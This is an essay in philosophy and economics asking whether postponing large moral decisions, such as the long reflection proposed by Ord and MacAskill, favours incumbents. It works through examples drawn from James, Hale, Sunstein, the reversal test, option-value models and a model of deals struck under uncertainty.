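# Is Waiting Neutral? How Postponing Large Moral Decisions Can Favour Those Already in Power

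## The case for waiting and the objection to it

The long reflection is a proposed period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Its best-known advocates are the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Supporters think that people alive today know too little about ethics to settle the distant future for everyone who will live in it. They would postpone the largest decisions, such as whether to spread through the galaxy or build minds far more capable than human ones. Critics reply that waiting favours those who already hold power, because somebody has to run the world in the meantime and they are well placed to do it.

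### Why an early commitment looks dangerous

Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, which MacAskill defines in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* as artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. If engineers learn to make such a system do what they tell it, they could give it a moral theory and have it arrange the world accordingly, or tell it to find out what is right and then do that. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he called the second course "quite a reckless thing to do", even though he has some sympathy with the view that there are moral truths for a machine to find.

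His reason is that moral theories diverge more as technical limits fall away. Hedonistic utilitarians want to maximise good experiences, while preference utilitarians want to satisfy as many preferences as possible. They agree about most things today, because people generally want what improves their experience. But an agent with almost no technical limits would build a very different world for each group. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in defence of waiting, gives a sharper example from population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theorists first subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare, so anyone below the threshold counts as a loss. If the threshold is 2, a billion people with a welfare of 1 each count as plus one billion for the totalist and minus one billion for the critical-level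 theorist. A machine that maximised the total might keep adding such people until resources ran out, and if *For A Deep Reflection* has the structure right, each addition would make the world worse on the critical-level view.

An error of that size would matter less if people could correct it later. Lock-in is the state in which they cannot, because values, institutions or a distribution of power have become extremely hard to change. Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, illustrates it with a "world in chains". A totalitarian regime whose main aim is to perpetuate itself lasts perhaps twenty years, long enough to put surveillance into every room of every house. AI systems that watch the recordings and flag suspicious behaviour then keep the regime in power for another hundred years, during which it acquires even better tools. Ord does not know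 whether this could happen and hopes that it could not. Well-meaning designers could also cause lock-in if they gave a superintelligent system the wrong theory and the means to protect its goals. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours warned, in its introduction to a 2022 interview with MacAskill, that a bad practice which people fail to end now may stay for ever.

By MacAskill's estimate, the theory would very likely be wrong. Moral uncertainty means being unsure what one morally ought to do, as opposed to being unsure about the facts. MacAskill, who wrote his doctoral thesis on it, recommends spreading one's confidence over the rival theories and choosing the action that does best in expectation across all of them. In the 2018 interview, he put about half of his own confidence on the view that every moral claim is false. He sets that half aside when deciding what to do, because if nothing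 matters then no choice can be wrong. He said that the theory he likes best among the rest was "certainly wrong", and he gave any philosopher a very low chance of holding the right views.

He also makes a historical argument in an earlier interview, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Aristotle was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many questions, yet he thought slavery was justified because it made good things possible for some people. It would be odd if the present generation were the first without a comparable blind spot. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. If they did so today, they might take factory farming.

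The case for waiting rests on option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known instead of committing now. A teenager who has no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education will leave more careers open. Waiting brings this gain only if the choice is still open later and the person who eventually makes it knows more than the person who waited. How much the gain is worth to everyone else depends on who makes the choice.

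Later people may not know more about ethics, however. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill that if the abolition of slavery and the rise of democracy were luck, another thousand years might bring a return to the average. MacAskill answered that moral progress is not in general a random walk. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, rests his hopes on the same long record of improvement, but he calls the progress mysterious, and a trend that nobody can explain is weaker grounds for a forecast. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that anyone who denies that more reflection would help should probably want less of it than now, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. That argument addresses only the amount of reflection. Its quality may depend more on the conditions, including who is free to speak and who controls what others hear, and a longer period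 under bad conditions could leave people further from the truth.

### The long reflection and its proposed lengths

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes a plan of three phases, which *What is existential security* sets out. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential) is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. In the passages of the book that *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes, the reflection aims to find a final answer to which future is best. If there is no true answer, Ord would settle for the one on which people would converge under an ideal process of reflection. If they would not converge, he would look for the best conciliation between the remaining views, and in an endnote he considers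 a bargain in which the worldviews divide the galaxies among themselves.

The proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of several thousand. In the book, Ord guessed centuries or more. In the interview that MichaelA reproduced, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years; later in 2018 he said "perhaps" a million years. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute gives a figure of tens of thousands of years. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists these figures side by side, along with Dai's "thousands or millions" from 2019.

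Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long the philosophy would take. The figures mostly concern how much humanity would lose by waiting, which looks tiny beside the time available. MacAskill compares the wait with the few minutes that a person should surely spend thinking before choosing a career. The comparison depends on how long the future is. If the future lasts one billion years, a wait of ten thousand years is one part in a hundred thousand, or about seven hours in a life of eighty years. A few minutes would fit a much longer future, and MacAskill points out that stars will burn for another hundred trillion years. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it might reach. He gave that as an upper bound in 2026, in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, and said he would ideally want thousands of years.

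In the same exchange, Ord said that the long reflection would not ban all new technology. People would delay radical steps, such as superintelligence or a diaspora through the galaxy, until they were sure that the risk was low, could not avoid it, or had found a safer version. Ord also does not want a formal structure. He observes that philosophy has had none for three thousand years, and that an official process could get stuck in traps that a messier one would escape. MacAskill described a more elaborate process in 2018, in which AI systems would do moral philosophy, present arguments and perhaps even devise new experiences that bear on moral questions, while humans kept the final judgement or handed it over gradually over a very long period.

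The two accounts are hard to reconcile on timing. Ord says he envisaged the reflection as coming before superintelligence, and he believes MacAskill did too. Yet MacAskill had described a society with vastly more intelligence at its disposal than ours, in which obedient AI systems might already run the economy. Dai firmly favours the earlier date and doubts that security can come first at all. He thinks humans are too easy to manipulate and too attached to power and status for anyone to guarantee that the process will stay on course in its early stages. These disagreements about philosophy and safety also affect who would be in charge. Somebody would have to stop others from building superintelligence until the reflection was over, or the reflection would take place in a world where somebody already had it.

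### Viatopia

In 2026 MacAskill moved to a broader idea he calls viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. According to a note to the Forethought essay, a viatopia has an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

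He contrasts this with two older attitudes. Utopians choose an ideal end state and aim for it. Their record is poor even leaving atrocities aside, since most of the perfect societies imagined by past thinkers look dreadful to later generations. Others distrust grand designs and would fix the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill is more sympathetic to that approach but thinks it inadequate for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once and people will need some way to rank them. He had told 80,000 Hours that, even as a moral philosopher, he had no clue what a good society with advanced AI would look like. Viatopia is meant for someone in that position. The aim is to secure things that would be useful for reaching almost any end state, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and a wide range of futures still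 open.

MacAskill's provisional list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopian structures, since a reflective society would be of little use if a coup could easily topple it. But structures that are this hard to overturn are close to lock-in. MacAskill would entrench a way of deciding in order to keep the answers open, and that way of deciding limits how open the plan can be.

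He also dropped the assumption that the reflection must be very long. Superintelligence could supply so much thinking that the process "might not need to last very long in calendar time", and he considers it unwise to build a long wait into the definition. *For A Deep Reflection* goes a little further and suggests that reflection with AI assistance might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. This version removes most of the delay and most of its downsides. It keeps the original proposal's order of events, which is to think first, with the best help available, and make the irreversible decisions afterwards.

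### The objection

When a large moral decision is postponed, someone must govern in the interim, someone must write the rules under which people reflect and finally decide, and someone will hold the most capable AI systems. Each of these positions offers a way to shape the result, and incumbents, meaning the people, companies and states that already have power, wealth or technology when the interim begins, are the most likely to hold them. If that is right, choosing to wait is itself a large decision with winners and losers, and people would have to make it before the reflection that was supposed to inform such decisions.

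Waiting could thus favour those already in power through government, procedure and technology. The objection applies even to a caretaker who sincerely wants an open debate, because that caretaker still has to decide which disputes are urgent and whose complaints can wait.

People sympathetic to the long reflection have noticed parts of this problem. *Reading List Preview*, whose author is broadly interested in the project, asks who belongs to the "we" that Ord repeatedly uses. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, and the author replies that most people alive at the time took no part in the Renaissance and that nobody asked them whether they wanted its results. MacAskill himself said in 2018 that a sudden leap to very capable AI frightened him most, because the idiosyncratic preferences of a small number of people could then determine the very long-run future. Lock-in can fix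 a distribution of power as well as a set of values, and a society that carefully avoids locking in its values can still drift into locking in who holds power.

The objection that waiting favours incumbents is different from the claim that waiting is impossible, though readers often confuse the two. There are good arguments for the second. In another interview, Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that it is extremely difficult in practice for humanity to go slow on technology, since a country that holds off may see others move ahead. MacAskill thought it very unlikely that events would follow his own orderly sketch. Stocker's sceptical essay, *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues among other things that rivals would have reason to break the wait early. If waiting is impossible, nobody can profit from it, so the charge of favouring incumbents applies only where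 some postponement takes place. That postponement need not be complete or global, because even a pause on one technology in a few countries creates an interim with somebody in charge of it.

The other claim is that waiting would never end. Stocker wonders why people who had managed ten thousand years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the economist who dismissed the proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), prefers an unregulated economy of emulated human brains to an "eternal long reflection". An endless wait would be a serious failure, since the good future that justified it would never arrive, but it would not have to be unfair. A society could in principle postpone for ever and still share power widely. The objection that waiting favours incumbents can also apply to a three-year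 wait with a fixed end date, if a single company runs the systems that everyone consults in that time.

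## What it would mean for waiting to be neutral

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to give a large estate to the tenants who farm it. The members cannot agree on whether the owner's family acquired the land fairly, so they appoint a commission and postpone the vote for ten years. Meanwhile, the tenants keep paying the owner 1 million a year in rent. If the tenants complain, the members can answer that they have not taken sides. That may be true of their intentions, but the owner still receives the rent during the delay, so neutrality needs an exact definition.

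### Aim, effect and justification

A policy has neutrality of aim if the people who adopt it do not mean any side to gain. The legislators meet this standard if they postponed the vote only because the old deeds were hard to interpret. Neutrality of effect is more demanding, since it requires that no side actually gains. The legislators fail this standard because, over ten years, the owner collects 10 million that the tenants would have kept if the bill had passed at once. Neutrality of justification requires that the reasons given for the policy be ones both parties could accept, such as "Nobody knows yet who has the better claim." Someone who argues instead that "landowners must be able to rely on their titles" assumes much of what the owner wants to prove.

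In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with deeply different religions and moral outlooks could share fair institutions. He thought that a just state should not set out to promote any one of these outlooks, but that even free institutions would inevitably help some gain followers and cause others to lose them. He considered it futile to try to cancel this out. He also discussed procedural neutrality, under which a state would justify its principles without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality. He said his own theory did not meet that standard because its principles have moral content. He instead looked for reasons that citizens with different outlooks could all accept, which is close to what other philosophers call neutrality of justification.

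Rawls excused the side effects of institutions that he took to be just, asking them to be neutral in aim but not in effect. Advocates of a long reflection might borrow this position to defend waiting, but people who postpone a decision start from whatever institutions they have, just or not.

The usual reason for waiting, that humanity may be wrong about ethics, seems about as neutral as a reason can be, but it is still hard to accept for someone who regards the delay itself as the wrong. In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) brings up Stephen Douglas, the American senator who wanted national politicians to take no position on slavery before the Civil War. That policy left people enslaved in the meantime. Sandel asks how Rawls can oppose slavery and reject Douglas's position without relying on a fuller moral view. Rawls's defenders can say that slavery violates equal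 citizenship, but that is a moral commitment Douglas's supporters did not share.

### The argument in premises

Critics of waiting make claims of quite different strength. The weakest is only that postponing is a choice:

1. People who could decide a question now must either decide it now or not decide it now.
2. If they knowingly take one of these courses, they have chosen it.
3. So people who knowingly postpone a decision have made a choice, and others may ask them for their reasons.

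A stronger version adds a claim about who gains:

4. Until people decide, some distribution of rights, wealth and power stays in force.
5. Compared with deciding now, this leaves incumbents better off or gives them more say over the eventual decision.
6. So postponing favours incumbents.

The strongest version adds a moral principle:

7. A choice that favours some people needs the same justification whether the choosers create the advantage or leave it in place.
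8. So postponing needs as much justification as acting.

It is hard to deny that postponing is a choice, provided that the people concerned know they could decide. A medieval king did not postpone the settlement of the galaxy, because he did not know it was something he could decide. But showing that postponing is a choice does not show who benefits from it. That depends on the comparison in premise 5, a factual claim that may be true of one postponement and false of another. The benefit does not depend on anyone choosing to wait, since the owner would collect the same rent if a flood closed the legislature for ten years. The final conclusion depends on everything above it, including the moral principle in premise 7. It is weaker than it may sound, because it places the same burden on people who want to wait as on people who want to act.

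### James on leaving a question open

A well-known source for the idea that postponing is a choice is *The Will to Believe*, an essay by the American philosopher William James that appeared in book form in 1897. James was defending the right to hold religious beliefs without proof. He called the decision between two hypotheses an option, and he called an option forced if there is no way to avoid both sides of it. "Go out with your umbrella or without it" is avoidable, because you can stay at home, but "Accept this truth or go without it" is forced. Princeton University's course notes on the essay add that "do X now or don't do X now" is always forced, since a person who declines to choose has in effect chosen not to do X. By postponing the bill, the legislators in effect chose not to pass it this year, even if they call postponement a third course.

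James also saw that people have to act while they wait. A man who puts off religious belief until he has enough evidence will live in the meantime more or less as if religion were not true. If it is true, he loses its benefits just as surely as if he had denied it. James compares him to a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman because he is not sure she will prove an angel. Scepticism, on this view, is the "option of a certain particular kind of risk". Similarly, the legislators treat the estate as the owner's for ten years, just as they would if they had found in his favour.

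Preferring caution is itself a value judgment. William James distinguished the duty to believe truths from the duty to avoid errors, and observed that the two can conflict. Someone who would rather believe nothing than believe something false puts the second duty first, and no amount of evidence can establish that they should. Similarly, a society that would rather delay a good future than risk a permanently bad one may have excellent reasons, but not everyone has to share them.

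But James only partly supports critics of waiting. He concluded that people may choose which risk to run, which permits them to believe but puts no extra burden on those who hold back. He also thought it wise to wait when an option is not forced or little depends on it. A chemist can spend a year testing a hypothesis and lose only the year. For James, one mark of a trivial option is that people can reverse the decision if it turns out badly. An advocate of the long reflection could use this test to defend waiting, because people can end a wait but may never be able to undo the settlement of the galaxy. The suitor in James's example hesitates indefinitely, but he might have lost nothing by asking for a month to think. The tenants are in a worse position than he is, because they will not get back each year's rent, whatever the result of the vote.

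### Hale and Sunstein on standing aside

The legislators might admit that they have made a choice and still insist that they have done nothing to the tenants. Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, attacked this kind of defence in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He was replying to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted government to do little beyond preventing violence and fraud, enforcing contracts and performing a few similar tasks. Hale argued that when officials protect property, they leave the owner alone but also force everyone else to keep off, including people who use no violence.

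He applied this reasoning to someone with no money. No law forbids such a person to eat or to grow food, but the law does forbid him to eat food that other people own and, in every settled country, to farm land unless he owns it or the owner agrees. He must therefore work on an owner's terms or starve. On this account, the government acts throughout the ten years of waiting. For example, if a tenant stops paying rent but stays on the land, a court will order him off and the police will remove him.

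Hale repeatedly denied that calling something coercive condemns it. He thought that workers coerce employers when they threaten to leave, and he had no wish to stop them. He objected that people demand a special justification for coercion they recognise, such as a new tax, but none for coercion they fail to recognise, such as rent. He compared them to someone who sees a streetcar conductor give one passenger $4.95 in change and another five cents, and who thinks this unfair because he didn't see the first pay with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. A person who looks only at what the state takes from the rich similarly overlooks the legal rights that made them rich.

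A status quo baseline is the existing distribution of rights, wealth and power when people use it as the standard against which they must justify any change. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found such a baseline in *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. According to the summary of his 1987 article in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003), Sunstein thought the judges' main mistake was to treat the market under the common law, the rules built up by courts over centuries, as part of nature. With that market as the baseline, a law that moved money towards workers looked like interference, while the rules that had produced the original distribution did not look like government action. According to a review of his later book *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein accused the Court of using the status quo in this way to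 judge government inaction as well as action.

Bernstein disputes the history. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, granted that his original article "was not a work of legal history", though he found Bernstein's picture incomplete. What the judges of 1905 had in mind matters little to the question of waiting. If a government created a distribution and enforces it every day, its officials are involved even when they choose not to change it.

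### Ten years of rent

How much the owner gains from the delay depends on what the legislature would otherwise have done. If it would have given the land to the tenants for nothing, he gains 10 million, or about 12.6 million if he saves each year's rent at 5 per cent interest. If the bill would have failed, he gains nothing and spends ten years at risk of losing the land, so the postponement favours the tenants, who still have a chance of getting it.

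Now suppose that the bill would pass but would compensate him. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a rent of 1 million a year for ever is worth 20 million. If the bill pays him 20 million, he can earn 1 million a year in interest, so he has no financial reason to care whether the vote comes now or later. If it pays only 12 million, he would earn 600,000 a year, and each year of delay is worth 400,000 to him. In general, if the rent is R, the interest rate is i and the compensation is C, a year's delay is worth R − iC to the owner, so he gains more from delay when the compensation is lower.

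The legislature could also change the terms of the wait by having a court hold the rent and pay the whole sum, with interest, to whichever side wins. Both sides would go without the money for ten years, which is probably harder for the tenants, but the delay would no longer decide who gets it. This works for rent because money is easy to store and hand over, but it would not work for the owner's power to decide who farms which field, or for the years a tenant spends under a landlord he should never have had.

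It also wouldn't stop the owner from influencing the result. He can use his other wealth to hire lawyers and fund sympathetic research, and he has a further advantage if the bill needs more than a simple majority. For decisions about the long-term future, a better chance of winning at the end could matter far more than income during the wait, since a decade of rent is a limited sum and the final decision may last for ever.

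### Replies to the argument

Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Pushing someone into a river, for example, is worse than failing to pull him out, even if he drowns either way. On this view, a legislature needs a better justification for taking the owner's land than for waiting, because taking the land does something to the owner, while waiting only allows the tenants' situation to continue. If this is right, premise 7 is false and the strongest version of the argument fails.

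Hale's account of property makes this reply less persuasive in the case of the estate, because officials do something to the tenants whenever they enforce the rent. Hale also noted that the law already treats some failures to act as wrongs. A driver does nothing wrong by starting his car, but if he then carelessly fails to brake, he must compensate the person he hits. A legislature that granted the titles and maintains the courts seems to be in a similar position.

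The owner still has a case, since he may have bought the land at full price under the law as it stood. Hale accepted that such a buyer deserves more sympathy than someone who gave nothing for his rights, but pointed out that the law gives no such protection to an ordinary job or to a skill acquired at great cost. Some postponements also need hardly any enforcement. Nobody has to use force to keep a distant galaxy empty while it is out of reach. Once somebody can reach it, keeping it empty means stopping them, so the people who wait are no longer merely allowing something to happen.

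Another reply is that if nothing is neutral, delay cannot be wrong for lacking neutrality. Immediate reform would favour the tenants just as plainly as delay favours the owner. Hale wrote that moving control of a factory from its owner to officials or a union would change who imposes the constraint but not the amount of it. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a recent essay, objects to writers on the left and the right who quote Hale as if he were condemning capitalism in particular.

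I find this reply convincing against anyone who condemns delay just because it isn't neutral, but it equally undermines anyone who recommends delay because it is. Both sides then have to compare the options and say who benefits from each, how much, and whether those people should benefit.

Finally, a choice that favours one side may still be the right one. Suppose that the bill would transfer the land without compensation and that the commission is certain to discover who has the better claim. The land is worth 20 million, and ten years of rent is worth about 7.7 million in today's money. Let p be the probability the legislators give to the tenants being in the right. If they pass the bill now, land worth 20 million goes to the wrong people with probability 1 − p. If they wait, 7.7 million in rent goes to the wrong people with probability p. At p = 60 per cent, the expected loss is 8 million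 from passing the bill and 4.6 million from waiting. At 80 per cent, it is 4 million from passing the bill and 6.2 million from waiting. Waiting has the lower expected loss when p is below about 72 per cent.

So legislators who think the tenants are probably right may still do better to wait, even though only the owner benefits from waiting. This calculation leaves out the human harm of delay and gives a lost million the same weight whoever loses it. The result also depends heavily on the commission. The threshold falls below 72 per cent if its members might reach the wrong answer, and falls further if the owner can influence them.

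### The reversal test

People may also favour waiting for the less respectable reason that they are used to things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their own service and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

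The test applies to anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity. If they also think it would be bad to reduce it, they should explain why the present level happens to be best. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Most people who think raising it would be bad also think lowering it would be bad, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly right.

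The reversal test works well against a baseline that nobody has examined. If a legislator refuses to halve the rent during the ten years and would also refuse to raise it by half, he owes the tenants some reason for thinking that 1 million is the correct figure. He may have one. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs of a transition can justify leaving things alone, as the costs of switching to the metric system might in the United States. They also accept an argument from risk if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because a change may also turn out better than expected.

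The reversal test is less useful against a preference for waiting as such. An advocate of the long reflection might oppose committing humanity to either total utilitarianism or a rival theory, and she does not have to believe that the world is at its best today. She can appeal to option value, which a society keeps only while it is committed to neither theory. The earlier argument from *For A Deep Reflection*, that the present amount of reflection is unlikely to be exactly right, has the same form as the reversal test and supports waiting.

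Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test for harder cases. In their example, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and people use a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and without intervention everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that, if that is right, there is a strong case for using the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

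The same steps can be applied to the commission's ten years. A fire destroys some records and threatens to add five years to its work, so the legislature pays for new maps that save five years. Then copies of the lost records turn up, and the commission can finish in five years instead of ten. Nobody would burn the maps to keep the vote in year ten, so there was a good case for making them even without the fire. But this argument only supports learning faster, and legislators can't use it to justify voting in year five with only what they would have known by then without the maps.

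The tests also deal with consequences, so they cannot settle whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. They are less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of possibilities is more likely to contain a best point. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way for people who prefer the status quo to meet the burden of proof, and that they overestimated how many situations the reversal test is useful in.

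The double test also depends on an ambiguity in "status quo". The phrase can mean the present level of something, or the default outcome, which is what happens if no one makes a new decision. For the estate these are the same, because the owner goes on collecting 1 million a year if the legislature does nothing. They differ for a technology that is advancing quickly. A pause keeps the technology at its present level but changes the default outcome, which is that it continues to advance. People who impose a pause and people who refuse one can therefore both claim, with some justification, to be preserving the status quo.

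## Whose options waiting keeps open

The case for a long reflection rests on option value. Economists have studied option value since the 1970s, in decisions about land and, more extensively, business investment. Their formula for it assumes that whoever waits will also make the later choice, but most people who lived through a long reflection could not count on making that choice.

### The formula

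A planner who leaves an old forest standing can still clear it next year, but cannot bring it back once it is cleared. Two papers from 1974 worked out what this implies. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefit and justify restricting it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average, as they often do, make irreversible decisions more often than they should. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average result.

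To write the idea down, let a be an action, let θ be the facts that nobody knows yet, and let u(a, θ) be the value of the action if those are the facts. E means the average over all the possible facts, weighted by their probability, and max means the value of the best action. People who choose now take the action with the best average, so they expect max E[u(a, θ)]. People who learn the facts first can take the best action in each case, so before they learn anything they expect E[max u(a, θ)]. Option value is the difference:

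E[max u(a, θ)] − max E[u(a, θ)]

Fisher (1997) returned to the 1974 model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* and showed that this difference is never negative. People who have learned something can always ignore it and act as they would have without it. Fisher also noted that waiting gains nothing unless the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it.

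This formula leaves out what happens during the wait. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, includes it by comparing the whole expected value of waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments. In its example, a planner must choose between preserving and clearing a forest whose value is uncertain. Waiting and then preserving the forest yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not, while waiting and then clearing it yields 140 either way. A planner who waits will therefore preserve the forest only if it proves valuable. On the chapter's figures, clearing the forest at once is better than permanently committing to preserve it, and waiting is better than both.

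Waiting affects the two sides of this dispute differently. The forest stands while the planner waits, so conservationists get what they want for the time being and farmers lose a season of crops. A planner who leans towards preservation therefore loses nothing by waiting for more information, while one who leans towards farming has to give up those crops to get it, much as the tenants in the earlier example pay rent while the commission studies the deeds.

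Waiting can keep one option open while closing another. Some people argue that governments should postpone action on global warming until the science improves, because they cannot recover the money they spend on it. But the OECD notes that the warming that happens in the meantime may also be irreversible. Postponing a decision about how to share power could close options in the same way, if the strong become stronger while everyone else reflects.

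The gain varies a great deal even for ordinary environmental decisions. The OECD cites work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where option value mattered much less than conventional questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents valued another year of learning at more than 75 per cent of what they were willing to pay, on average, for the improvements. The gain would be even harder to estimate for moral questions, because nobody knows how much people would learn from a century of ethics.

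### A choice between two moral views

Suppose a society must commit the distant future to one of two moral views, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right. The future is worth 100 if the society chooses the right view and 20 if it chooses the wrong one, so committing now is worth 60 on average. If the society waits, it loses 10 to the delay but learns which view is right and gets 100, so waiting is worth 90. Before subtracting the loss from delay, learning raises the expected value from 60 to 100, so the society should wait as long as that loss is less than 40.

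Now suppose that some people, the outsiders, may have no say in the later decision. With probability r, whoever makes that decision acts on what the society has learned, and the outsiders get 100. Otherwise they get 20. They pay the 10 in either case. To them, waiting is worth

100r + 20(1 − r) − 10 = 80r + 10

Waiting is worth more than 60 to the outsiders only if r is above 0.625. If r is 0.5, it is worth 50 to them, so they would rather commit now. It is still worth 90 to someone who is sure to control the later decision and wants to follow the right view. The outsiders wait just as long and learn the same things, but only the person in control has the option.

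The threshold depends on what outsiders get if the decision-maker ignores the reflection. If he picks one of the two views at random, they get 60 on average instead of 20, and waiting is better for them whenever r is above 0.25. If he leaves them with nothing, r has to be above 0.7. Two people could therefore agree about r and still disagree about waiting, because one expects a random choice and the other expects outsiders to get nothing.

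Doubts about the reflection itself have the same effect. Let q be the probability that it reaches the right answer, and suppose outsiders get 20 if it reaches the wrong one. They then get 100 only with probability q × r, which has to be above 0.625. If the reflection is 80 per cent reliable and the decision-maker is 75 per cent likely to act on it, the probability is 0.6, which is too low.

These figures assume that outsiders could obtain the 60 by committing now, which is doubtful if incumbents would make today's decision as well.

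### When several people share control

The standard model has no r because it has no outsiders. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi 1993) sets out a version in which a single decision-maker chooses in every period and receives information along the way. Better information never lowers what she can expect to achieve. Her actions in the meantime do not affect what she learns, so nobody in the model can bias the research by controlling the forest.

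Information can do harm when several people share control. Suppose a reform would affect three people. Each has a 50 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 50 per cent chance of losing 4, independently of the others. A free test would tell all three whether they would gain or lose. Someone who could decide alone after the test would adopt the reform only if he would gain from it, so the test would be worth 0.5 to him.

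If they vote after the test instead, the reform passes whenever at least two of them gain. Each gains 1 with probability 3/8 and loses 4 with probability 1/8, for an average loss of 1/8. Without the test, they would all vote against the reform and lose nothing. So all three would refuse the test, even though it is free, unless they could agree beforehand to compensate the loser.

Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, found this effect in a much more general model, in which voters learn how a reform affects them by trying it. The voters who can swing today's decision are biased against experiments, because experimenting makes them less likely to still hold the deciding votes afterwards. Society therefore experiments too little, and the option value can even be negative. In an earlier version, Strulovici (2008) showed that such a society experiments less than any one member would if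 they could dictate future decisions.

Voters in the model learn by trying something new, not by waiting, so the model is not a direct argument against waiting. If anything, it predicts that they will keep their safe existing policy for too long. But it does show that people who would like to know the answer may still have good reason to resist searching for it. A minority might oppose a long reflection because it expects to lose the vote afterwards, even if it has no doubt that philosophy makes progress.

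One remedy is to limit what later majorities can do. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, built a simpler model for the laboratory. In it, the majority may abandon a policy after good news for a minority, because its members expect a future majority to pass the policy without their support. The best voting rule in the model allows no votes in the intermediate stages. People who can trust such a commitment have less to fear from what others might learn.

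### Deals that depend on ignorance

The owner and the tenants could make their own commitment by settling before the commission reports. If each side thinks its chances are even, both may prefer half the land for certain to a gamble on all or nothing. Once the commission has reported, the winner has no reason to share.

Fin Moorhouse applies this reasoning to advanced AI in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Moorhouse focuses on an intelligence explosion, a period in which such systems greatly speed up scientific and intellectual progress. He accepts that delaying commitments with lasting consequences is generally wise, but argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out.

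His main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take nearly all future resources, unless they agree to share. Suppose also that they agree on the odds and are both risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average.

In a simple model, each side values a share x of future resources at √x. At even odds, a gamble on everything or nothing is worth 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5. A guaranteed share of 25 per cent is worth the same, because √0.25 is also 0.5, so each side will accept any guaranteed share above 25 per cent instead of gambling. An equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each side.

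When the stronger side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the gamble is worth 0.9 to it, so it now demands at least 0.9², or 81 per cent. The weaker side would accept anything above 1 per cent but can get at most 19 per cent. Once everyone knows who has won, the winner demands everything and no deal is possible.

Moorhouse uses a logarithmic function, under which each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. In his version, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. At even odds, each side would accept as little as 100 units, so both have even more to gain from a deal. The table shows how much of the total is left to divide after each side gets the least it would accept.

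| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's minimum (square root) | Weaker side's minimum (square root) | Left to divide (square root) | Left to divide (logarithm, Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | about 2% | 8.8% |

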